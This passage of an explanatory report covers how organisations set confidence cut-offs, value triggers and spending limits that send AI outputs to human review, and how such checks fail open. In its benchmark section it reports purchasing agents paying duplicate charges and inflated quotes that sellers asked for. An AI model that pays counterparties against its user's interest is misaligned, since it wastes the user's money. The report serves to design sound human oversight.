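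When some errors do more harm than others, checking the outputs with the lowest confidence scores is not always the best use of a reviewer's time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could act on it, and the resources the review would take. In its test on public data, ranking outputs by all these factors nearly tied with ranking them by risk of error alone on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of outputs. Ranking by all the factors did better on another measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers could act on.

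Muric and Minton work out the best pair of cut-offs for a given review budget. To get as many decisions right as possible, people should review the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5, because reviewing a case with probability p prevents an average of p or 1 − p errors, whichever is smaller. Other aims change which cases people should review. F1, a common measure in record matching, combines the share of declared matches that are real with the share of real matches that the system finds. To maximise F1, people should review cases around a point below 0.5.

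In their simulations, the first reviews helped most and later ones added little. With 20% of cases under review, the best possible F1 was about 0.93. On scores from their own record-matching system, they calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. This second figure is a projection because they had no correct answers for those pairs. They calculated the expected errors from the scores, assuming that the scores were perfectly calibrated and that reviewers made no mistakes.

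There may be no cut-off that keeps both errors and reviews within an organisation's limits. In that case, Lonkar advises concluding that the system isn't ready to run on its own, rather than loosening a limit after seeing the test results.

### Approving a cut-off with graded outputs

The calculations so far need either a trustworthy probability or a known released error rate. An organisation can estimate the error rate by grading a sample, but if it tries many cut-offs on the same sample and keeps the best, it may pick one that did well by luck, as happened with one of the text classifiers in the last section. Alves and Vermeersch say that their method does not guarantee a bound on the error rate.

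Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a workflow in which one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and comments on it. If the score reaches the cut-off, the workflow releases the answer. Otherwise, the first model revises it. If no answer reaches the cut-off within a set number of attempts, the case goes to a person. A release rule therefore combines a cut-off with a limit on attempts, such as "a score of at least 0.95 within four attempts". Their main study used three cut-offs (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and limits of one to ten attempts, which makes 30 candidate rules.

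Before any grading, the organisation sets the highest released error rate it will tolerate (5% in the study) and the risk it will accept of approving a rule that exceeds that rate (10%). It then runs the workflow on pilot tasks. The software assigns each task one of the three cut-offs at random and stops at the first answer that passes, which an expert grades right or wrong. Tasks on which no answer passes need no grade, but the organisation still includes them when calculating the automation rate.

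One grade can apply to several rules. If an answer first passes on the third attempt, every rule with the same cut-off and a limit of three or more attempts would have released it. A rule with a different cut-off might have released a different answer, so the grade doesn't apply to that rule.

For each rule, an exact binomial test then calculates the chance of finding so few errors if the rule's true error rate were 5%. Suppose experts grade 200 answers that a rule would release and find 3 wrong. At a true error rate of 5%, the expected number is 10, and the chance of finding 3 or fewer is about 0.9%.

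Whether 0.9% is low enough depends on how many rules the organisation is testing. If 30 rules had an error rate of 5% and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 96%. Cho and Sun therefore divide the 10% among the rules, using a standard correction called weighted Holm. The three rules that allow all ten attempts get about 1.1% each because they automate the most at any cut-off. The other 27 get about 0.25% each. When a rule passes, the remaining rules split its share, so their tests become a little easier. The rule with 3 errors in 200 would pass if it allowed ten attempts. If it allowed fewer, it would fail unless enough other rules had already passed.

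The organisation picks the approved rule with the highest automation rate in the pilot. If no rule passes, a person handles every case. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) pursues the same aim for systems that answer only once, looking for the cut-off that accepts the most outputs within an error limit.

### What the method achieved

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, such as how much a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales were highest. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, scored them. Accuracy rose from 53.6% on the first attempt to 88.7% on the tenth, so if every final answer had been released, about 11% would have been wrong.

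They set aside 1,000 questions for evaluation and repeated the approval procedure 30 times for each number of expert grades. They also tried simply releasing an answer once the verifier had given several high scores in a row, which needs no grading.

| Method | Average automation rate | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expert grades | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 expert grades | 11.45% | 1.19% |
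| 3,000 expert grades | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 expert grades | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of 0.90 or more | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of 0.95 or more | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores in a row of 1.00 | 1.30% | 0.00% |

With 1,000 grades, the method approved a rule in only 3 of the 30 repetitions and sent everything to people in the other 27. With 5,000 grades, it approved the same rule in 29 of 30. That rule released the first answer to get a perfect score within ten attempts, and it automated 25% of the questions. So the extra grades mostly made the method more likely to approve this one rule. The error rate barely changes because it is measured on much the same set of about 250 released answers each time, of which 3 were wrong.

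Most of the grades tested rules that failed, because the two lower cut-offs release far more answers. Probably no more than one grade in eight tested the rule that succeeded. An organisation that already suspected only a perfect score would be good enough could have tested that rule alone, with many fewer grades.

The heuristics either broke the 5% limit or automated almost nothing. The one that came closest required five scores in a row of at least 0.95, and it exceeded the limit by less than a percentage point. With 769 released answers, that excess could be due to chance. This heuristic may be the better choice for some organisations, although the 5% limit rules it out regardless of costs. It released about 519 more answers and 41 more errors than the approved rule, so if experts make no mistakes, it is cheaper overall whenever an error costs less than about 13 reviews.

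The study also has a practical weakness, in that no financial analysts graded the answers. Cho and Sun used the benchmark's grading program, corrected its mistakes with help from an AI coding tool, and dropped 377 questions that had no reliable answer. Experts would disagree on some cases, and their time would be the main expense. Collecting the AI's answers cost about $317, while 5,000 expert grades would cost $20,000 at the invoice example's $4 per review.

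### Why a stricter rule can release more errors

Raising a cut-off or allowing fewer attempts never increases the automation rate, and neither change necessarily lowers the released error rate.

One reason appeared in the last section: if some band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it, raising the cut-off past that band removes good outputs. Retries add another reason, because changing the cut-off can change which answer the workflow releases. Cho and Sun prove this with a small made-up example of three tasks. On every task, the first and third attempts are right and the second is wrong. The verifier gives these scores:

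| Task | Attempt 1 (right) | Attempt 2 (wrong) | Attempt 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.25, the workflow releases A's first answer, B's second and C's third, and one of the three is wrong. With a cut-off of 0.50, A's correct first answer no longer passes, so the workflow tries again and releases A's second answer, which is wrong. Two of the three answers are then wrong. With a cut-off of 0.75, all three tasks go to the third attempt and all the answers are right. The automation rate is 100% at all three cut-offs.

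Allowing more attempts can also raise or lower the error rate. With the cut-off at 0.25, allowing one attempt releases one answer, which is right, for an error rate of zero. Allowing two attempts raises the error rate to 50%, and allowing three lowers it to 33%.

Retries also had opposite effects at different cut-offs in a separate test by Cho and Sun on 1,476 especially hard financial questions. With a cut-off of 0.90, retries raised the error rate, because 13.5% of answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that passed later. With a cut-off of 1.00, 2 of the 32 answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 2 of the 238 that passed later. Allowing ten attempts therefore cut the error rate from 6.25% to 1.48%, although 32 answers are too few to be confident about the first figure.

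An organisation therefore can't assume that a new rule is safe just because it is stricter than one it has already approved, and has to grade the outputs that the new rule releases without human review.

### How many outputs to grade

The simplest case is one rule, fixed in advance, with no errors in the sample. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance that n independent outputs would all be right is 0.95 to the power n. This falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 graded outputs without an error support the statement that the released error rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence. The general formula, which Lonkar also gives, is

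n ≥ log α / log(1 − η)

where η is the limit on the error rate and α is the accepted chance of approving a rule that doesn't meet it.

If the organisation tests ten rules, it can divide the 5% chance of a wrong approval equally, giving each rule 0.5%. Each rule then needs 104 graded outputs without an error. If the rules differ only in their cut-off and each case gets one attempt, the organisation can test them all on one sample, because every output that passes a high cut-off also passes the lower ones. At least 104 outputs in that sample must pass the highest cut-off.

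| Limit on released error rate | One rule fixed in advance | Each of ten rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 210 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

A 5% limit is too loose for the invoice company. It would allow 48 wrong payments a day among 970 auto-applied invoices, costing $9,700. Having the clerk check all 1,000 invoices would cost about $5,000, including the errors the clerk misses. On the company's figures, auto-applying a group of invoices costs less than reviewing them only if fewer than 2.5% are wrong, so the company needs at least 119 grades.

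These are minimum numbers, and a good rule can easily fail with them. A rule with a true error rate of 1.2% has only about a 49% chance of getting through 59 outputs without an error. A larger sample that allows a few errors is safer. By the same binomial test, one error is acceptable in 93 outputs, two in 124 and three in 153. The organisation has to choose the sample size beforehand. If it starts with 59, finds an error and keeps grading until the numbers look better, its real chance of approving a bad rule is higher than 5%.

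The amount of grading needed depends largely on the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In Cho and Sun's simulations with a 10% limit, 600 grades were enough to approve a suitable rule nine times out of ten when its error rate was 5 percentage points below the limit. When the error rate was only 1 point below, it took 16,300 grades to approve the rule as often. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the grading needed, and Cho and Sun prove that no procedure can avoid this growth. Running the AI more often doesn't help, because its logs record how often answers pass but not whether experts would accept them.

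On the hard financial questions, this kept a rule that looked safe from being approved. The rule, which required a perfect score within ten attempts, had an error rate of 1.48% on the full set of pilot questions. With up to 800 grades and a 5% limit, the method approved nothing in any of 30 repetitions. With a 10% limit, it approved that rule in 22 of 30. A low automation rate can therefore mean that the AI isn't good enough, or that nobody has graded enough of its work.

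### What an approval depends on

Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if live cases resemble the pilot cases and neither the models nor the rule has changed since the pilot. After a change like those in the last section, such as a new model or a new invoice layout, the organisation has to grade a new sample.

The cases in the sample also have to be independent. Lonkar warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate evidence. If 59 graded invoices come from six suppliers, and the software either reads a supplier's layout correctly or doesn't, the sample is closer to six observations than to 59.

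Even when all this holds, the limit applies to the average. If few invoices are handwritten, a company could meet a 1% limit overall while the system misreads a tenth of them. A separate limit for handwritten invoices would need its own sample.

### Round numbers from elsewhere

A cut-off of 0.8 or 0.9 from a vendor's guide or another company's system comes without any of this evidence. The same number can have very different effects:

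| System | Cut-off | Automation rate | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of AI-written peer reviews | 0.80 | 79% | 5.3% |
| Doku's hospital pathways | 0.80 | 3% | 7.0% |
| Cho and Sun's hard questions, one attempt | 0.90 | 32% | 13.5% |
| Alves and Vermeersch's internal-state classifier | 0.53 | 62% | 5% |

The first row comes from *Sem-Detect* (2026), a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a review of a scientific paper. A cut-off of 0.80 automated most of its work but almost none of the hospital software's. The cut-off of 0.53 in the last row worked well despite being low, because that classifier's raw scores were much lower than its actual accuracy. Raising it to 0.9 would have needlessly sent many correct answers to reviewers.

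Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* recommends an estimated accuracy score of 80% or higher for custom document-reading models, and close to 100% for financial or medical records. Some models provide this score after training. The recommendation does not set a cut-off for the confidence score on each field, but the two are easy to confuse because both are percentages and the same page discusses both.

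The invoice company can check its cut-off of 80 by grading 119 random invoices that scored 80 or more. This would cost $476, about four days of its current spending on review. If all 119 are right, auto-applying invoices that score 80 or more probably costs less than reviewing them. To find out whether the cut-off should be higher, the company should grade invoices that score just above it, for example between 80 and 85. If clearly more than 2.5% of those are wrong, the clerk should review invoices in that range.

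## When should the value at stake trigger review?

Organisations add value triggers because no single confidence cut-off suits both a $60 invoice and a $60,000 one. The cost rule from the last section also gives the amount at which a review becomes worthwhile.

### The cost rule turned round

Under that rule, review is cheaper when (1 − p)L > c + rL. Solving for L, the cost of an error, instead of p, the probability that the output is correct, gives the value trigger:

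L > c / ((1 − p) − r)

For the invoice company, a review costs $4 (c) and the residual reviewer error (r) is 0.5%. If an invoice is 99% likely to be right, a review is worthwhile when an error would cost more than 4 / (0.01 − 0.005), or $800. At 99.5% or above, a review isn't worthwhile however much an error would cost.

If a clerk catches 80% of errors, the trigger under the other version of the cost rule is c / (0.8(1 − p)), so there is always an amount large enough to justify a review.

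| Probability that the invoice is right | Trigger if 0.5% are still wrong after review | Trigger if the clerk catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $89 | $100 |
| 97.5% | $200 | $200 |
| 99% | $800 | $500 |
| 99.5% | none | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | none | $5,000 |

These figures are the cost of an error, which is usually less than the invoice amount. If a wrong amount costs the company a fifth of the invoice on average, an $800 trigger means reviewing invoices above $4,000.

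### Why organisations still set fixed limits

When scores are high, a small error in the score changes the formula's result a lot. If an invoice scores 0.99 but invoices like it are right only 98% of the time, the first version of the trigger should be $267 instead of $800. To show that large invoices are at least 99.9% accurate, the company would need 2,995 of them graded without an error, which takes about 150 days if 20 arrive per day. A fixed limit doesn't need this evidence, and it works even when scores are badly wrong, as GPT-5.6-sol's were in Sánchez's test.

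Averages are also a poor guide to losses that an organisation can't survive. Suppose a $400,000 payment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going to the wrong account. The average loss is $4, so a $4 review isn't worth it by either formula. But a company that would be bankrupted by losing the $400,000 might sensibly pay for the review anyway.

Sometimes a person reviews a decision because someone has to answer for it. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to AUD 500 for food spoiled in power cuts. Seven AI agents check the customer's cover, the weather and signs of fraud, and work out the payment. An employee then decides whether to pay, even when the claim is for AUD 250. On such small claims the check may well cost more than it saves, but Allianz wants a claims professional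 to be responsible for every payout.

### What can trigger a review besides the amount

An irreversible action may deserve review even if it involves little or no money. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes that AI agents check company rules before they act, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is about to place a $45,000 order. A manager has to approve the order because it is above a $10,000 limit and irreversible. Deleting a supplier's records would also be irreversible, but it has no price, so a spending limit would not trigger a review.

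A decision's effect on a person's rights or health can also be a reason for review. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026), claims handlers see potential rejections of food-spoilage claims. Wrongly paying an AUD 300 claim costs the insurer that amount, but wrongly rejecting it costs the customer, who may not complain, so the insurer might never find out. Some laws also require a human decision in such cases, whatever the amount.

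The value at stake depends largely on how people will use an output. Lonkar points out that a date can be a minor detail in a search index but critical when it determines a filing deadline. He recommends setting the importance of each field for each workflow before testing begins. Publishing an output outside the organisation also raises the stakes, because a company can correct an internal price list but can't take back one it has emailed to 5,000 customers.

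Payments to a new counterparty are riskier because there is no history to compare them with. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when payment firms must have customers confirm their identity with two factors, such as a password and a phone. Customers do this check, not staff, but the same kinds of trigger apply. Customers must confirm their identity when they change their list of trusted payees or set up a series of identical payments to one payee. Later payments to those payees can go through without confirmation.

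The last common trigger is a cumulative total. Under the EU rules, an online payment of up to €30 can skip confirmation only while earlier payments since the last confirmation total no more than €100, or number no more than five. British contactless cards have had similar limits, which UK Finance, the banks' trade body, gives as £100 for one payment and a cumulative limit of at most £300 before the customer has to enter a PIN.

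### Spending limits for purchasing agents

AI agents that buy things need most of these triggers at once. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets the user either approve the final purchase or approve limits in advance and have the agent buy alone. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000.

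AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that a user can set: a range for each payment, a total budget, the permitted sellers, how often the agent may pay, and the dates. Ordinary software with fixed rules must check these limits, so a language model can't make exceptions. *Think Before You Act* lets the agent decide whether a rule applies. That may be necessary for questions such as whether an action is irreversible, but ordinary software should compare amounts with limits.

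A limit can block a payment without sending it to a person for review. When a payment breaks a limit in AP2, the agent receives an error message, and a developer still has to build the step that asks the user what to do. *Provable Authority* (2026), another proposed protocol, includes a human approval step. In its worked example, an agent handles a routine $3,800 invoice from an established supplier within its own authority. The limits are $5,000 and $25,000, and two people must approve any payment above $25,000. Their approval covers only that payment and doesn't raise the agent's limit.

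A purchase can be within budget and still be wrong. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 purchasing tasks each, with simulated sellers and real but tiny payments. In one task, the agents had a budget of $0.024 and had made 12 purchases at $0.001 each when a seller asked them to pay again for a document they already had. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again and finished at $0.013. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document from another seller for $0.010 and finished at $0.022. Because the agent that made the mistake spent less, a budget low enough to stop it would also have stopped the correct purchase.

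Across all the models, agents paid 52 of the 108 repeat charges they met. They also paid more than the listed price in 60 of 343 encounters with inflated quotes. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors, while Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine repeat charges it met. Each model attempted each task only once, and the researchers' company, BlockRun, is not neutral, since it operates the gateway through which the models ran. Still, the researchers' advice to check receipts and list prices before paying follows directly from the errors they found.

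### Small payments that add up

A limit on single payments is easy to get around by splitting the bill. If a supplier sends three invoices for $4,000 instead of one for $12,000, none of them reaches the invoice company's $10,000 trigger. This can be fraud, or the supplier may just bill in stages. The remedy is to keep a running total for each supplier over, say, 30 days, so that the workflow holds the third invoice for review.

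Running totals can fail when requests arrive at the same time. Suppose an agent has $1,000 left in its budget and makes two requests for $600 at once. If the software checks both before recording either, both will pass. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, prevents this by checking the daily, weekly and monthly totals and reserving the money in a single step.

Setting a separate spending limit for each payee also means that total spending can grow whenever someone adds a payee. Dakota, a payments vendor, therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

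The software that keeps the totals can also be faulty. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for AI agents, one agent can hand part of its budget to another. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed over minus $100 would have gained $100. It also let agents keep running after they had spent their dollar budget. The developers fixed both faults in the next version, but such faults are a good reason to test a limit with zero amounts, negative amounts and an exhausted budget before relying on it.

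A single fault repeated many times can do more damage than someone deliberately splitting payments. If it affects 1,000 invoices a day at $300 each, the workflow pays out $600,000 in two days without any payment coming near a $5,000 limit.

The right remedy depends on the fault. If the workflow sends every $300 payment to the same wrong account, a $5,000 limit on the running total for each receiving account will hold the seventeenth payment, after $4,800 has gone out. If it pays every supplier twice, each supplier's total is only $600, but the company's daily total doubles, so a trigger on the daily total would catch the fault. If it mixes up the suppliers' bank details, every total can look normal, so the company needs to count changes to bank details, or release a small batch after each software change and check where the money went before releasing the rest.

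### When the amount itself is wrong

A value trigger usually tests an amount that the AI has read from a document, so a misreading can prevent review. If the system reads an $18,400 invoice as $1,840, the invoice falls below the $10,000 limit and isn't reviewed. This error is fairly harmless, because the company pays too little and the supplier asks for the rest.

Some of Lonkar's examples are worse, such as a dropped minus sign. If the system reads a $3,000 credit note as an invoice, the company pays $3,000 that it should have deducted, leaving it $6,000 worse off. A $5,000 limit wouldn't trigger review because the payment is only $3,000. A limit can also fail if the system ignores currency. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, a £9,000 invoice is worth $11,700, but a $10,000 limit would miss it if the system compared only the numbers.

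Lonkar proposes arithmetic checks. On an invoice, the total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. If the plumber's invoice lists $1,600 for the work and $240 in tax, a total of $7,840 can't be right. A person should look at any invoice that fails, whether the AI misread it or the supplier added it up wrongly. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the sums still work if the system gets the currency wrong on every line.

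The company should therefore also compare the invoice total with a source the AI didn't read, such as the purchase order. It should apply the trigger to the amount the payment program is about to send, converted to dollars, and escalate any invoice with no clear currency. The amount must not change after approval. Under the EU rules, a customer's confirmation is valid only for a specific amount and payee, and any change to either cancels it. For a batch of payments, the confirmation covers the total amount.

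People can also enter the limit in the wrong unit. In the AP2 specification, the range for a single payment is in cents, but the example maximum of 100.50 looks like dollars, as does the example total budget of 1000.00. A developer who assumed cents throughout and entered a $1,000 budget as 100000 could authorise $100,000. A test payment just above the intended limit would reveal the mistake.

### Combining value and confidence

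An organisation can escalate a case if either its value or its confidence calls for review, or only if both do. It can also use a grid, with a stricter confidence cut-off for each higher band of value. The EU payment rules contain a grid of this kind, shown here with the largest payment that can skip confirmation:

| Largest payment | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, bank transfers |
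|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.010% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the fraudulent share of the money that the payment firm itself handles over 90 days. A firm with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can let payments of up to €250 through if a real-time check of each payment finds nothing suspicious, such as an abnormal location. If its rate stays above the permitted level for two quarters in a row, it must stop using the exemption in that band until the rate falls back to that level. At the top of each card band, the highest permitted rate implies an average fraud loss of 5 to 15 cents per payment. The caps therefore roughly follow the cost rule that a higher value requires a lower chance of error.

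The invoice company could build its own grid from the cost rule. Suppose an error costs a fifth of the invoice on average, a review costs $4, and the clerk catches 80% of errors. The cut-off for each band is then 1 − 4/(0.8L). To keep the example small, suppose also that the scores are well calibrated and take only three values. The table shows what happens to a day's 1,000 invoices:

| Invoice amount | Typical cost of an error | Cut-off | Score 0.998 | Score 0.98 | Score 0.92 |
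|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | $50 | 0.90 | apply 480 | apply 90 | apply 30 |
| $500 to $2,000 | $200 | 0.975 | apply 272 | apply 51 | review 17 |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | $1,000 | 0.995 | apply 32 | review 6 | review 2 |
| Over $10,000 | $3,000 | 0.9983 | review 16 | review 3 | review 1 |

Each cell's expected loss is the number of invoices times the chance of an error times the cost of an error. For the 17 invoices in the second row, that is 17 × 0.08 × $200, or $272. Review prevents 80% of that loss. Adding up the cells gives the daily cost of each way of combining the triggers. The simpler rules use one confidence cut-off of 0.975 and one value trigger of $10,000.

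| Rule | Reviews | Losses that remain | Losses plus review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $1,703 | $1,703 |
| Review if both triggers apply | 1 | $1,511 | $1,515 |
| Value trigger alone | 20 | $1,290 | $1,370 |
| Confidence cut-off alone | 50 | $1,069 | $1,269 |
| Review if either applies | 69 | $848 | $1,124 |
| Grid | 45 | $848 | $1,028 |

Requiring both triggers is nearly as bad as having no review, because it lets through every large invoice with a high score and every doubtful one under $10,000. The grid prevents as much loss as the either-or rule with 24 fewer reviews. It drops 30 reviews of small, doubtful invoices and adds 6 reviews of larger invoices that are 98% likely to be right, and each group happens to have an expected loss of $120.

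The grid's advantage depends on accurate scores, though. If the system starts giving 0.998 to a group of invoices and 8% of them are wrong, both rules will still hold those over $10,000 but let the rest through. Checking a grid's cut-offs also requires graded invoices from every band, and the upper bands may have few. A company without that evidence is probably better off with the either-or rule.

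Cases can also fall just short of several triggers at once. A $9,500 invoice from a supplier the company has used only twice, with a score just above the cut-off, would pass all three checks. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) addresses a similar problem in deciding whether to automate whole jobs at a bank. Its method scores each job for four kinds of risk and allows automation only if every score is below 0.70 and the weighted average is below 0.60. A job that scores 0.65 on all four passes each separate test but fails the average. The weights and limits are expert judgements, and a company processing invoices would have to choose its own.

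### Many triggers or few?

The argument for many triggers is that each catches losses the others miss. A budget doesn't catch a repeat charge, and a limit on single payments doesn't catch a large payment split into smaller ones. The EU rules accordingly combine amounts, running totals, new payees and signs of unusual behaviour.

The argument for flagging few cases is that people stop checking when too many are flagged. InsurTech Insights mentions an insurer whose fixed rules flagged 80% of claims. Staff had no time to check the flags and dismissed them all. This is an undated anecdote about one company, but at that rate the flags did little to separate risky claims from safe ones.

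Fixed limits also go out of date as prices rise. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority stopped imposing one on contactless payments in March 2026, and firms with strong fraud controls can now set their own. According to the FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*, the change lets firms respond to inflation and new technology and gives them a reason to improve fraud prevention. Firms must still refund customers for unauthorised payments, so a limit that is too high costs them money. The FCA expected most firms to keep their existing limits for now. Under its guidance, a significant rise in fraud may indicate that a firm no longer qualifies to set its own limit, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

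In insurance, too, the claims company Crawford expects some simple claims to go all the way to approval without an adjuster (Insurance Journal, 2026). Allianz already processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025 and sent uncertain cases to experts.

Counting automated checks separately from human reviews resolves part of the disagreement. Software can refuse an exact duplicate or an inflated price without involving anyone, so a company can have many checks but few reviews. In one scenario in *Think Before You Act*, an agent tries to contact an unverified supplier, and the rules lead it to choose a verified one instead of escalating.

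For checks that do need a person, the company can record which trigger escalated each invoice and whether the clerk found an error. Suppose a review costs $4 and the clerk catches 80% of errors. If an error costs $50, a trigger pays for itself when more than 10% of the invoices it holds are wrong. If an error costs $3,000, the break-even rate falls to about 0.17%. The calculation should include only invoices that no other trigger would have held. In the example above, the $10,000 trigger holds 20 invoices, but the confidence cut-off would have held one of them anyway, so only 19 count. A trigger meant to prevent a ruinous loss may go years without finding an error, so the company shouldn't remove it for that reason alone.

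## How do low-confidence outputs get applied anyway?

A low-confidence output can take effect even when an organisation has a sensible cut-off and a clerk ready to review it. Usually this happens because a step in the escalation path has failed or somebody has built a way around the path. A workflow fails open if it lets the output take effect when a step fails, and fails closed if it holds the output. In a benefits system that fails open, an accusation of fraud may take effect without review.

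The table covers a workflow that pays every invoice unless something stops it. In that design, nearly every failure is open.

| Link | Failure | The doubtful invoice | Cost of failing closed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The invoice has no score, and the rule checks only for low ones | Goes out | A review, or a wait until the software can score it |
| Score | The scale changes from 0–1 to 0–100 | Goes out | All payments stop until somebody corrects the cut-off |
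| Score | An average hides one bad field | Goes out | More reviews, because any doubtful field holds the invoice |
| Rule | The comparison is wrong or the limits are too wide | Goes out | More reviews of correct invoices |
| Rule | The cut-off dates from an earlier model | Goes out or waits, depending on the new scores | Reviews of everything until somebody grades a new sample |
| Router | A retry, batch job or second channel skips the check | Goes out | Payments stop whenever the record of the check is missing |
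| Queue | A time-out approves the invoice | Goes out | Late payments and a growing backlog |
| Override | A standing exemption covers the invoice | Goes out | Frequent interruptions for staff |
| Outcome | The clerk's correction never reaches the payment record | Goes out with the machine's amount | Payment waits until the correction arrives |

### What each default costs

Suppose the invoice company's scoring software is down for a day, and 10 of that day's 30 doubtful invoices are wrong. At $200 per error, failing open costs $2,000, minus the $120 saved on review. Failing closed holds all 1,000 invoices because none has a score. Reviewing them all would cost $4,000 and take a clerk who can check 60 a day about 17 working days, so failing open is cheaper in this example.

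A better option than either is for the workflow to hold the invoices and score them once the software is running again. The clerk then gets the usual 30, and the rest go out a day late.

Holding results for specialists to check can add only a few minutes in a hospital, where a day's delay would be unacceptable. Before Çinpolat's laboratory introduced its release software, specialists checked every emergency result, and the median time to a verified result was 47 minutes. Afterwards, the software released 65% of emergency results automatically, and the median was 41 minutes. If the software failed closed and held every result, a typical emergency result would therefore take about six minutes longer, provided the laboratory still had enough specialists for the old workload. If it had since cut staff, the delay could be much longer.

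Failing closed may also lead people to press for the check to be removed, because somebody is waiting for every held case and notices the delay. Çinpolat's laboratory loosened one of its rules, but it had evidence for doing so. The software at first held results for several tests when the value was too low for the analyser to measure. Specialists found that they could approve these results without trouble when the values agreed with the patient's earlier ones, so the laboratory stopped holding them.

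### Missing, rescaled and averaged scores

Programs often store a missing score as NaN ("not a number"), which in most programming languages is neither above nor below any number. A rule that holds invoices scoring below 80 therefore lets an invoice with no score through, while a rule that pays invoices scoring 80 or more and holds everything else would stop it. Both rules give the same result for every invoice that has a score, so testing only those invoices won't show which rule the developer wrote.

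The analysers in Çinpolat's laboratory measure cloudiness and discolouration in blood samples, which can distort some tests. A result goes to a specialist if that reading is too high or if the analyser can't get one.

A change of scale can disable the cut-off for almost every invoice. Suppose the company's cut-off is 0.80 and the vendor's next version reports scores from 0 to 100. The plumber's misread total now scores 62, far above 0.80, so the company pays it. The opposite change is much less dangerous. With a cut-off of 80 and scores from 0 to 1, every invoice would go to the clerk, who would probably report the problem within the hour. The software can reject any score outside the expected range to make both mistakes fail closed.

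An average confidence score can hide a low score on one field. Suppose an invoice has 20 fields, and the invoice total scores 20 while the other 19 fields score 99. The average is 95, so the invoice passes a cut-off of 80. Applying the cut-off to the lowest score would hold this invoice, but it would also hold many correct ones. If each field has an independent 2% chance of scoring below 80, about a third of invoices would be held. The company could instead apply the cut-off only to the total, currency, supplier and bank account, which would hold about 8% of invoices.

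Laboratories have the same difficulty, because a single unusual value can hold up a whole report. Çinpolat cites an estimate that a healthy person who has 20 blood tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the normal range. The chance is this high because laboratories usually define the normal range for each test to exclude about 5% of healthy people.

### Wrong comparisons and limits that are too wide

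A comparison can be wrong for only some scores. If a program treats scores as text, it compares them one character at a time, as in alphabetical order. "62" comes before "80", so the workflow correctly holds the plumber's invoice. But "9" comes after "80", so an invoice with a score of 9 goes straight to payment. An invoice with a score of 100 goes to the clerk, because "100" comes before "80". A developer who tested the rule only with a score of 62 would conclude that it worked.

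In the electrolyte case at Çinpolat's laboratory, the software applied its rules correctly, but the limits were too wide. Electrolytes are salts in the blood, such as sodium and potassium. To set the limits, the laboratory had widened the normal range by the measurement error that quality standards allow. The software released results inside those limits unless another rule held them. The delta check, for example, held a result that differed too much from the patient's last one, which for sodium meant a change of more than 5%.

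While validating the system, laboratory staff found that small disturbances, such as unstable voltage or a change in the conductivity of the water, could shift electrolyte results slightly. The software kept approving the shifted results. Suppose the normal range for sodium is 136 to 145 and the allowed error is 4, so the software releases anything from 132 to 149. A patient whose true value is 143 gets a reading of 147. That is within the limits and less than 3% away from an earlier reading of 143, so it also passes the delta check.

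Specialists caught the problem during validation, when they were still checking results themselves and a column beside each result showed whether the software would have released it. The laboratory then narrowed the limits to the normal range, which in this example would stop the software from releasing the 147.

The narrower limits still wouldn't catch a true value of 138 that reads as 142. A disturbance that shifts every sample is easier to see in the average of many patients' results, and Çinpolat lists the lack of a real-time check on such averages as a shortcoming. Çinpolat reports that few samples were affected, but didn't measure how often the software approved results it should have held.

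A cut-off can also go out of date when a vendor updates the model. To fail closed, the company can store the model's version with the cut-off and hold every output for review if a different version is running. Those reviews could cost $4,000 a day until somebody has graded a sample from the new model. Keeping the old model running in the meantime is much cheaper, if the vendor allows it.

### The cut-off that British police raised and lowered again

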